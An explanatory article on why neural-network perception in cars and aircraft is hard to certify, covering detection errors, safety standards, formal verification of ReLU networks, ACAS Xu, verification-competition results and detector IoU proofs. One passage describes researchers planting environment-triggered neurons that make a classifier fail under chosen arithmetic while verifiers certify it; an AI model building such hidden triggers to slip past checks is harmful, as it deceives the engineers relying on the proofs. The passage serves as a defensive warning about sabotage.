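# Why learned perception in safety-critical vehicles is hard to certify

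## What does a vehicle's perception system do, and what would certifying it mean?

A vehicle's perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, what is on it and how those things are moving. In driver-assistance systems, driverless taxis and some aircraft functions under development, neural networks do much of this work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Mistakes in perception can kill people, so manufacturers and regulators would like the kind of assurance they already have for brake controllers and flight computers. Conventional assurance starts from a written statement of what the software must do, and nobody has managed to write a complete one for recognising a pedestrian.

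### From the kerb to the brakes

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car's camera records the scene as a grid of coloured pixels. Its lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, records the scene as a cloud of points. In this raw data, the pedestrian is a patch of pixels or a cluster of points, with no label to distinguish it from the lamp post next to it.

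The detector is a neural network that takes one camera image or lidar (laser) scan and marks the objects in it, giving each a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A *frame* is an image or scan together with the detector's output for it. The box is a rectangle on a camera image and a three-dimensional block with a position, size and heading on a lidar scan. Unless engineers have checked the scores against data, a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such boxes are right.

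Many detectors propose several boxes for the same person, so two short routines of ordinary code filter the output. One drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. The other, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box in a cluster and deletes the boxes that overlap it too much. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. IoU falls quickly as boxes move apart. If two boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 tall start in the same position, shifting one sideways by 10 pixels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.6, and shifting it by 20 lowers it to one third. Either routine can delete a real pedestrian's box, for instance when someone stands half behind a companion and their two correct boxes overlap.

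The tracker then links detections over successive frames to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction. It can keep tracking a person through a frame or two in which the detector misses them. Trackers commonly wait for a second or third detection before reporting a new object, which filters out false detections that last only one frame but slightly delays the reporting of real objects.

The planner uses the tracked objects to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and the control software turns that choice into brake pressure. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler version of this system as its working example. A learned pedestrian detector passes its detections to a fixed-logic controller, which brakes when a pedestrian is within a set distance. Because the controller does exactly what it was programmed to do, whether the car stops depends on the detector's output.

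Commercial systems are less tidy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects alongside "embeddings", lists of numbers that other networks use and that have no fixed human meaning. Tesla went further and replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, which learns the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions, although Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the popular contrast between the two companies is exaggerated. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems. He has a commercial interest in that view, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay,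 Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) offers an independent argument for it. An end-to-end network has no stable internal parts to which an engineer could assign a requirement, because retraining on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure. When a system outputs an explicit list of objects, an assessor can at least compare that list with what is on the street.

### Wrong detections and dangerous ones

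A false negative occurs when the detector misses an object, and a false positive occurs when it reports an object that isn't there. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, worked through both errors with Swedish automotive engineers for a camera system that detects animals on the road. Missing an animal could cause a collision, while a false detection could cause an emergency stop and a rear-end crash. Adjusting the detection threshold therefore lowers one risk but raises the other. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, filtered lidar car detections by their uncertainty and found that a stricter filter removed correct detections along with wrong ones, which would leave real cars out of the planner's input.

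To count errors, testers must also decide what an error is. The *ground truth* is the answer they treat as correct for a frame, usually a human label or a simulator's record. Patel and Jung count a detection as correct if they can pair it, one to one, with a labelled car at an IoU of at least 0.5. Their wrong detections therefore include boxes around empty road, loose boxes on real cars, second boxes on cars already paired, and boxes on objects that the labellers skipped. They note that they cannot rule out an unlabelled object under one of the "wrong" boxes they picture. In *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, Hoss (2023) lists the choices testers must make before counting, including the labelling policy, the treatment of half-hidden objects, the matching rule and timing, and concludes that the checklist itself is hard to formalise fully.

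If the camera's box for the pedestrian above is half a body-width too far left, its IoU is one third. Under the 0.5 rule, the test records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, although the car would very probably brake the same way.

A *misperception* is any detector output that differs from the ground truth, whether or not it is dangerous. A *hazard* is vehicle behaviour that can lead to harm in some situation, such as failing to brake for a person or braking hard on a motorway for no reason. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking (8 metres per second squared). If a pedestrian is 25 metres away, the car can travel another 13 metres before it must brake, which takes a little over nine tenths of a second. A sensor running at ten frames a second delivers nine frames in that time, less any lost to delays in the tracker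 and brakes. Three scattered misses among the nine may make no difference, but nine in a row means a collision unless the pedestrian gets out of the way. At 30 km/h, the car would still have room to stop after the same nine misses. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that there is no universal threshold for a critical error in position or speed, because the line between safe and unsafe errors depends on the situation.

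### When nothing is broken

Safety engineering developed around malfunctions, in which a loose cable, a flipped bit in memory or a sign error in the code stops the system from doing what its designers intended. Perception adds a different kind of failure, an *insufficiency*, in which every part works as built but the car still misses the pedestrian. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) built its standard 21448 around insufficiencies and names machine learning as an area where they matter. In one of its examples, an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The classification was not good enough for that sign in that setting, and ISO calls the circumstances that exposed the weakness a triggering condition. The specification can also be insufficient, as when a system cannot handle an unusual road sign because its specification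 left the sign out.

European law makes the same distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault, such as false and missed detections, fog and low sun.

The standard remedies for malfunctions do little about insufficiencies. Engineers protect against a failing computer by adding a second one and comparing their results. But if two working computers run the same detector and it misreads an image, both give the same wrong answer, so the comparison passes and the diagnostics show no error.

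Whether a weakness counts as an insufficiency also depends on the conditions the vehicle drives in. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. A detector that fails in the dark is a serious problem for a taxi but may not matter for a shuttle that runs only by day.

### What certification rests on

Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a product meets the requirements for its use. Under the European regulation, approval authorities or their technical services assess the automated driving system and issue a certificate for that type of system. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems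 on 24 June 2026 and built it around the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, also ties the argument to a particular operating environment, so a case for one city does not automatically apply to another.

Much of the evidence comes from *verification*, which checks the product against its written requirements, and *validation*, which checks that a product meeting those requirements will be safe enough on the road. If the detector is required to report every pedestrian within 40 metres, but the car needs 60 metres to stop from the speed it travels at, the detector can pass verification and the vehicle will still fail validation.

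Engineers verify conventional software by tracing it back to the hazards it must prevent. Starting from a hazard, such as the car not braking for an obstacle, they derive a safety goal for the vehicle, then requirements for the software, then a design, then code, and they record the link at every step. An assessor can pick any requirement and find the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise it, or pick any line and find out why it exists. For example, the requirement "Command full braking within 100 milliseconds when the reported distance falls below the stopping distance" might correspond to a dozen lines of code. A reviewer can read them, and a tester can try distances just above and just below the limit. Coverage tools then list the lines that no test has run, and engineers must either add a test for each one or explain why it is there. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine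 Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes much the same process in aviation from the perspective of two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier.

### Why a learned detector breaks the chain

If "detect every pedestrian" is at the top of the chain, the program needs a definition of a pedestrian. Czarnecki and Salay offer a sensible one: a person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Any reader can apply this definition, but a programmer cannot turn it into code, because it relies on the word "person" and the program receives only numbers. No one knows a rule over pixel values that picks out people wearing raincoats, using wheelchairs or carrying mattresses while leaving out statues and bus-stop posters.

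This is why developers use learning. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules can only partly define human categories, which also need examples. Their example of a partial rule, that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, would help to reject some false detections but would not help to find pedestrians.

A learned detector's training set takes the place of a specification. It is a poor substitute because it is necessarily incomplete and may under-represent dangerous situations, which tend to be rare. Successful training does not verify the detector, because it shows at best that the network fits the examples.

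The next link, from requirement to implementation, has no obvious endpoint in a learned network. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asks whether the link for "stop for crossing pedestrians" should lead to particular parts of the network or to a million training images of people crossing. In practice it can only lead to the images. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), developers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases but typically not to the elements of the network that fulfil it, so they can show that individual examples are covered, but not the general case. In the interviews behind *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), 7 of 19 practitioners brought up traceability and described the difficulty of finding the source of a missed performance target in a mixture of learned models and ordinary code.

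Tests also provide much weaker evidence. Coverage is a useful measure for ordinary code because different inputs run different lines. In a neural network, every neuron takes part to some degree in every computation, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. The first edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, listed 34 techniques for individual software units. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of them did not apply to learned components at all.

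They did not conclude that the chain is beyond repair. The requirement "identify pedestrians" can still be traced up to a hazard, and a team can write careful requirements for the data (so many scenes at night, so many with people half hidden) and check the data against them. This is worth doing, but no document establishes that a network trained on good examples will be right about the next street.

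Formal verification, which seems suited to that step, mathematically proves that a system meets a *specification* for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody has tested. A specification consists of an input condition and an output condition that must hold whenever the input condition does. A proof is only as good as its specification, and for perception both conditions are hard to write. The input condition should cover every image, within the ODD, of a street with a pedestrian in it, but nobody can express that set in pixel values, for the same reason that nobody can write the rule for "pedestrian". The output condition should be "safe", but whether a missing or misplaced box is safe depends on the car's speed, the distance, the frames before and after, and what the tracker and planner do with them. Engineers can write and prove narrower specifications, such as "for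 every image that differs from this photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, the class stays the same", but even a correct proof of this kind may not establish whether the car stops for the pedestrian.

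## What can be proved about a neural network, and how?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. The weights no longer change, and the output follows from the input by multiplication, addition and a few simple operations in between. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove things about such a function. It takes a network f, a set X of inputs (the specification's input condition) and a set Y of acceptable outputs (its output condition), and tries to settle one claim:

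for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.

Most verifiers look for a counterexample to the claim, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Finding one disproves the claim, and showing that none exists proves it. Often the verifier runs out of time before it can do either.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so it matters how far the verifier can be trusted. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true specification. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program is complete if it searches for counterexamples and reports "proved" whenever it finds none, because a true specification has no counterexample to find. Such a program's reports are useless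 as evidence of safety. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can certify a false specification, while an incomplete one only wastes engineers' time.

### Local robustness

For networks that classify images, the usual specification is local robustness, which requires that small changes to one given input leave the answer unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if

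for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ in every coordinate i, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The input set X is then a box centred on x. The output set Y contains every output in which the original class still has the best score. In an image, each coordinate is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, so δ limits how much each brightness value may change.

A proof covers every image within a given range of brightness changes at once, and even a tiny range contains more images than anyone could test. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each may stay the same or move up or down by one step out of 255, the number of different pictures has 1,466 digits.

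The specification uses the network's own answer for x as its reference. If the network labels a photograph of a pedestrian as a lamp post, a proof of local robustness at that photograph shows that the network also labels every nearby image as a lamp post.

### An interval pushed through two neurons

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. The activation function most widely studied in verification is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* when it is negative.

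Consider a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x − 1), y = a − b.

Suppose the input x ranges from −1 to 1 and an engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 0.6. The claim is true because y stays at 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network from those at the step before. Since x lies in [−1, 1], a lies in [0, 1]. The sum 2x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], so b also lies in [0, 1]. The method then bounds the output a − b between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, which puts y in [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.5]. The upper bound of 1 is valid but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.6.

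The looseness comes from treating a and b as if they could vary independently. In fact, a is 1 only when x is 1, and b is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no input produces both. The method misses this because replacing each neuron with an interval discards the fact that both depend on x. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the errors accumulate.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. In place of two numbers, the verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines that still mention x. Between −1 and 1, a never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. For b the verifier needs a line from below, and any line α(2x − 1) with α between 0 and 1 will do. With α = ¼, this gives b ≥ x/2 − ¼. Subtracting,

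y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x/2 − ¼) = ¾.

The x cancels, and the upper bound drops from 1 to 0.75. No other α gives a better bound here. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically, much as training searches for good weights. But 0.75 is still above 0.6, so the proof fails again.

*Branch-and-bound* gets the rest of the way by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose the verifier splits on whether a is active:

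- If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0. The sum 2x − 1 is at most −1, so b is 0 too, and y is 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then a is exactly x, with no approximation needed. The sum 2x − 1 now lies in [−1, 1], and the line with α = ½ gives b ≥ x − ½. So y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½.

In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves the claim. If the bound in either case had still been too loose, the verifier would have split that case again.

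### Why the exact problem is hard

Each ReLU whose state the bounds don't determine can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ. For a network of 300 neurons, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A better algorithm can usually avoid most of them, but probably not always, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause lists three yes-or-no variables or their opposites, at least one of which must be true, and the solver must say whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses together. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the clause "p or q or r":

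1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)).

This equals 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can contain one such piece per clause and add up the results, with an extra piece that keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. Whether the total can reach the number of clauses is a verification question, and answering it solves the original puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. It would also give a fast method for thousands of scheduling and planning problems that can be translated into 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

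NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that once their program had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled all the others. But because of the worst case, we can't confidently predict verification time from a network's size. A verifier can finish one network in seconds and run for days on another with the same number of neurons.

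### Aircraft collision avoidance

The field's best-known success concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that recommends turns for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the right advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about fitting it into certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no finite number of simulations could rule out a bad output between the tested points.

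Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle at which it lies
- the direction in which it is heading
- the speed of the aircraft carrying the system
- the speed of the intruder

The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network scores five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the output with the lowest score.

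Because every input is a physical quantity, an engineer can write requirements in ordinary sentences and translate them into ranges of numbers. For example, one of the ten properties in the study is that the network should advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Here, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left, and on almost exactly the opposite heading, and neither aircraft is flying faster than 400 feet per second. "Strong right" must have the lowest score for every combination of values in these ranges.

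To prove such properties, Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities that starts from a trial solution and repairs one violated inequality at a time. Reluplex repairs ReLUs in the same way. The trial solution may temporarily violate the rule that a ReLU outputs max(0, z), and Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only if five repairs of the same ReLU fail to settle it. In a test on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, most of them within ten seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

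The "strong right" property took a little over five hours to prove. Two properties about an intruder directly ahead held on all 42 networks where the team checked them. A property about distant, slow intruders held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time trying to prove that a network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in altitude, a property that covers almost the entire input space.

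The failures were at least as informative. Reluplex found an input on which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. This was false for 35 of 36 networks. The team decided that the requirement was wrong and the networks were behaving acceptably, since they strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Even with five well-understood inputs, the engineers had written a plausible requirement that did not describe what they wanted, and they found the mistake only because the requirement was precise enough to refute.

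The proofs are also limited to what the networks advise. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice avoids collisions. The proofs also do not check whether the five inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports that the intruder is on the right when it is on the left, the proved property still holds, but the aircraft turns the wrong way.

### Why pixels allow no such sentence

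ACAS Xu takes as input the other aircraft's distance, angle and speed, the kind of quantities that a car's perception system has to compute from pixels. Nobody can write down which pixel values mean "a pedestrian is near and on the left".

The range of values that each pixel takes across a collection of photographs is a poor way to specify the images that show a pedestrian, because images within those ranges may show none. Suppose two photographs show the same street and the same pedestrian in the same pose, dressed from head to toe in white in one and in black in the other. The smallest box of pixel ranges that contains both photographs lets every pixel of the figure take any value from black to white, independently of its neighbours. The box therefore includes an image of an empty street, in which all those pixels have the colours of the bare road. A specification that required the network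 to detect a pedestrian in every image in the box would require a false detection in that one.

Small boxes avoid this problem, because changing every pixel by one or two steps can't erase a person. This is largely why local robustness became the standard specification for image networks, although critics doubt that such tiny changes represent what happens on a road. Each proof covers only images very close to one photograph, so every photograph needs its own proof.

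### What current tools can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. An annual competition has compared them since 2020. It runs them on cloud computers of equal cost, awards 10 points for each correct answer and deducts 150 for each wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The organisers noted that the best tools had converged on using graphics processors to compute linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search.

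The ACAS Xu properties are now routine to check. The competition used 186 combinations of network and property and allowed just under two minutes for each, and three tools solved them all. MathWorks has offered the same task as a worked example for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since the first release of 2026.

Verification results are different for image networks. The table gives the results that Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu and on five sets of image classifiers.

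| Networks | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, everyday objects | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers, 10 classes | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
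| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Size alone explains little of this. The tool solved all 18 problems on VGGNet-16, which has 138 million weights, but failed on more than a third of the problems on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, that had fewer than 80,000 weights. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformers use operations that are harder than a ReLU to enclose between straight lines, and their designers had already made them unusually small so that verifiers might succeed.

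The table's unsolved counts for the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer sets are higher than an engineer would get with an ordinary mix of images and more time. The organisers of each set removed the images that an older, simpler method could already prove, and the time limit was 100 seconds per image.

The traffic-sign row is the closest to driving. The networks recognise German road signs, and the best of them was right on 96% of ordinary test images. Verification proved nothing about them and found a counterexample in 43 of 45 cases. These networks use weights restricted to +1 and −1 to save computing power, so they may be more fragile than most. Still, a good test score was compatible with almost no provable robustness. (The competition also includes simplified object detectors from the YOLO family, which raise questions of their own.)

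One group of verification problems avoids the pixel problem by placing an image generator in front of the network. The inputs are then the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The specification requires the predicted distance to stay close to the true one. Three tools solved all 21 cases. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but they do not establish whether a real camera would ever record those images.

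Several tools gave wrong answers. In one set, every problem contained a deliberately hidden counterexample, so a report of "proved" almost certainly meant a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 such proofs and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN reported none, though its own team had designed the test. NNV seemed to win the CIFAR-100 set, with 190 of 200 cases proved. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the threshold by up to a millionth, they counted 19 of those answers as wrong and NNV fell to last place. These results probably come from a statistical method that NNV's developers had added for large networks, which offers only probabilistic guarantees.

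The competition grew again the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 problems, including a new set on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN won again, and second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Competitive verifiers have evidently become much easier to write, but not much easier to trust. The 2025 organisers set a long-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

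The largest network in 2026 was still VGGNet-16, and most image problems still used pictures far smaller than a car camera produces. A two-megapixel colour frame has about six million input values.

### From the proof to the machine in the vehicle

The hand calculation above used exact numbers. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed count of binary digits and rounds after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In the common 64-bit format, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more digit than the format has. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The same happens at 2²⁴ in the 32-bit format.

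Every neuron adds up a list of numbers, often a long one. Because computers round as they add, the result can depend on the order of addition, which varies with the chip, the software library and even the number of images processed together. The deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function from its mathematical definition. On parallel hardware the order can also change from one run to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs.

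Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations so their bounds enclose the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that such bounds can still miss the number a real machine computes. Interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same order of operations and precision as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds fail for some sums. Checking one supposedly worst order, such as adding the largest numbers first, doesn't help, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the true worst order is NP-hard.

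To show that the precision and order of arithmetic matter in practice, researchers added a few neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. These neurons compute a sum such as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, whose result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and they make the network give wrong answers if the result matches a chosen computing environment. The researchers made two networks that respond to precision and three that respond to order. Each network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in an environment that did not trigger the wrong answers, and 0.11% in one that did. One of the order-sensitive networks, running on a graphics processor under the PyTorch library, got nearly every answer wrong when it processed images one at a time but worked normally when it processed them in batches of ten.

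The team then ran ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on these networks, including three versions of β-CROWN, a core component of the competition winner. A sound verifier should have certified none of the images. All ten set-ups caught the easiest order-sensitive network, and four caught the next, but none caught the hardest one or the network that reacts to precision. Missing the hardest order-sensitive network is a less serious failure because it never misbehaved in the eight environments the team tried, whereas the network that reacts to precision did misbehave as designed.

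No ordinary training run would produce neurons like these, so the experiment is mainly a warning about sabotage, for instance by a supplier who knows which chip the customer uses. In a network that hasn't been tampered with, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when two classes have almost equal scores. But in the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026, the organisers specified the software version on which every counterexample must work. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't make them valid on other machines.

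Few developers claim that their verifiers are sound under floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues stated that Reluplex did not guarantee this. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. DeepZ and DeepPoly's developers claimed floating-point soundness, but only for the exact-arithmetic output, and both tools failed on the precision trap. Among the 2026 entrants, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor, but their competition entry ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, and they know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary.

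They suggest making the deployed arithmetic deterministic and having the verifier reproduce it step by step. A vehicle manufacturer is better placed than most to do this, because it chooses the chip and the software. The proof would then hold only for that exact combination, so an update to the arithmetic library would require a new proof even if no weight in the network had changed.

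## What has been proved about object detectors?

Local robustness is easy to state for a classifier because it gives one answer per image. A detector gives a variable-length list of boxes, so an engineer has to decide which boxes matter before defining a property to prove. Researchers have mostly made the problem manageable by simplifying the detector, the property or both.

### Hundreds of boxes for one object

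Detectors in the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") typically lay a grid over the image and propose boxes in every cell. The small YOLO network in the 2025 verification competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, takes an image 52 pixels wide and uses a grid of 13 by 13 cells with five boxes each. It therefore outputs 25 numbers for each of 845 candidate boxes.

For each candidate object, many detectors predict how far its box departs from a fixed template called an anchor. Non-linear formulas then turn these offsets into a position and a size. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes candidates until the IoU between any two boxes of the same class is below a set threshold.

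When two boxes overlap too much, the detector keeps the one with the higher score, so a tiny change in a score can change which box it keeps. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide, and two candidates of the right size lie 5 and 18 pixels too far to the right. The nearer one has an IoU of 0.78 with the true box and a score of 0.80. The farther one has an IoU of 0.38 and a score of 0.79. Their IoU with each other is 0.51, so with a limit of 0.45, a common setting, the detector keeps only the nearer one. If noise raises the farther box's score to 0.81 without moving either box, the detector keeps the farther one instead, and a test that requires an IoU of 0.5 counts the pedestrian as missed.

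To prove that a detector keeps finding the pedestrian, a verifier has to rule out every harmful swap of this kind among the candidates. Most detector proofs stop before this step.

### Bounding the overlap

For two boxes A and B, the overlap measure is

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / (area(A) + area(B) − area(A ∩ B)),

where A ∩ B is the region that both boxes cover. The subtraction prevents that region from counting twice. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, give the example of a predicted box of area 6 and a true box of area 9 that share an area of 1. Their IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07.

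Verifiers work best with linear operations, but the IoU formula multiplies widths by heights and then divides. Interval arithmetic can bound the result, but only loosely. Suppose a predicted box matches a true box of 10 by 10 pixels on three sides, and the verifier has established only that the left edge is within one pixel of the right place. The predicted area then lies between 90 and 110, and the shared area between 90 and 100. Interval arithmetic pairs the smallest shared area with the largest predicted area and gets a lower bound of 90/(100 + 110 − 90) = 0.75. The opposite pairing gives an upper bound of 1.11, even though IoU cannot exceed 1. The true range is 0.9 to 1.

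Cohen and colleagues showed how to compute the exact range of the IoU. While two boxes overlap, moving one edge of the predicted box towards the matching edge of the true box always raises the IoU. The worst box therefore has each of its four edges at one end of that edge's interval, so checking 16 combinations finds it. If the intervals are so wide that the box could shrink to nothing, the lower bound is 0.

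### Finding a runway

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, applied this to a camera system that helps an aircraft land. Their specification, *box stability*, starts from one image s₀ showing a single runway, whose true box is g. It requires that

for every image s in Ω(s₀), IoU(b(s), g) ≥ t.

Here Ω(s₀) is the set of slightly altered versions of s₀, b(s) is the detector's highest-scoring box for the image s, and t is a threshold, set at 0.5. Unlike the local robustness of a classifier, this property depends on the ground truth, so a detector that is consistently wrong fails it.

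The method first uses an existing verifier to compute an interval for each of the four box coordinates that contains its value for every image in Ω(s₀). The new code then computes the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals can have. If that IoU is at least 0.5, the method certifies the image.

The team selected 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.6 to 2 kilometres from the runway, and shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels. The network has six layers and outputs four numbers, the coordinates of one box. It therefore avoids the hardest part of verifying a detector, which is handling multiple candidate boxes and the non-maximum suppression that chooses among them.

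The table shows the share of images certified when the verifier used linear bounds in the first step. White noise changes each pixel value independently by up to the stated amount, while a brightness change shifts all of them by the same amount.

| Change | Size | Grey levels (if pixels run from 0 to 1) | Certified with interval arithmetic for IoU | Certified with exact IoU range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
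| White noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

Computing the exact IoU range clearly helps, but it can't make up for loose coordinate bounds. When the team bounded the coordinates with plain interval arithmetic, they certified no images. An uncertified image may still be stable, because the coordinate intervals may include boxes that the network never produces. The white-noise percentages correspond to 35, 27 and 10 images out of 36, so four of the 40 are apparently missing.

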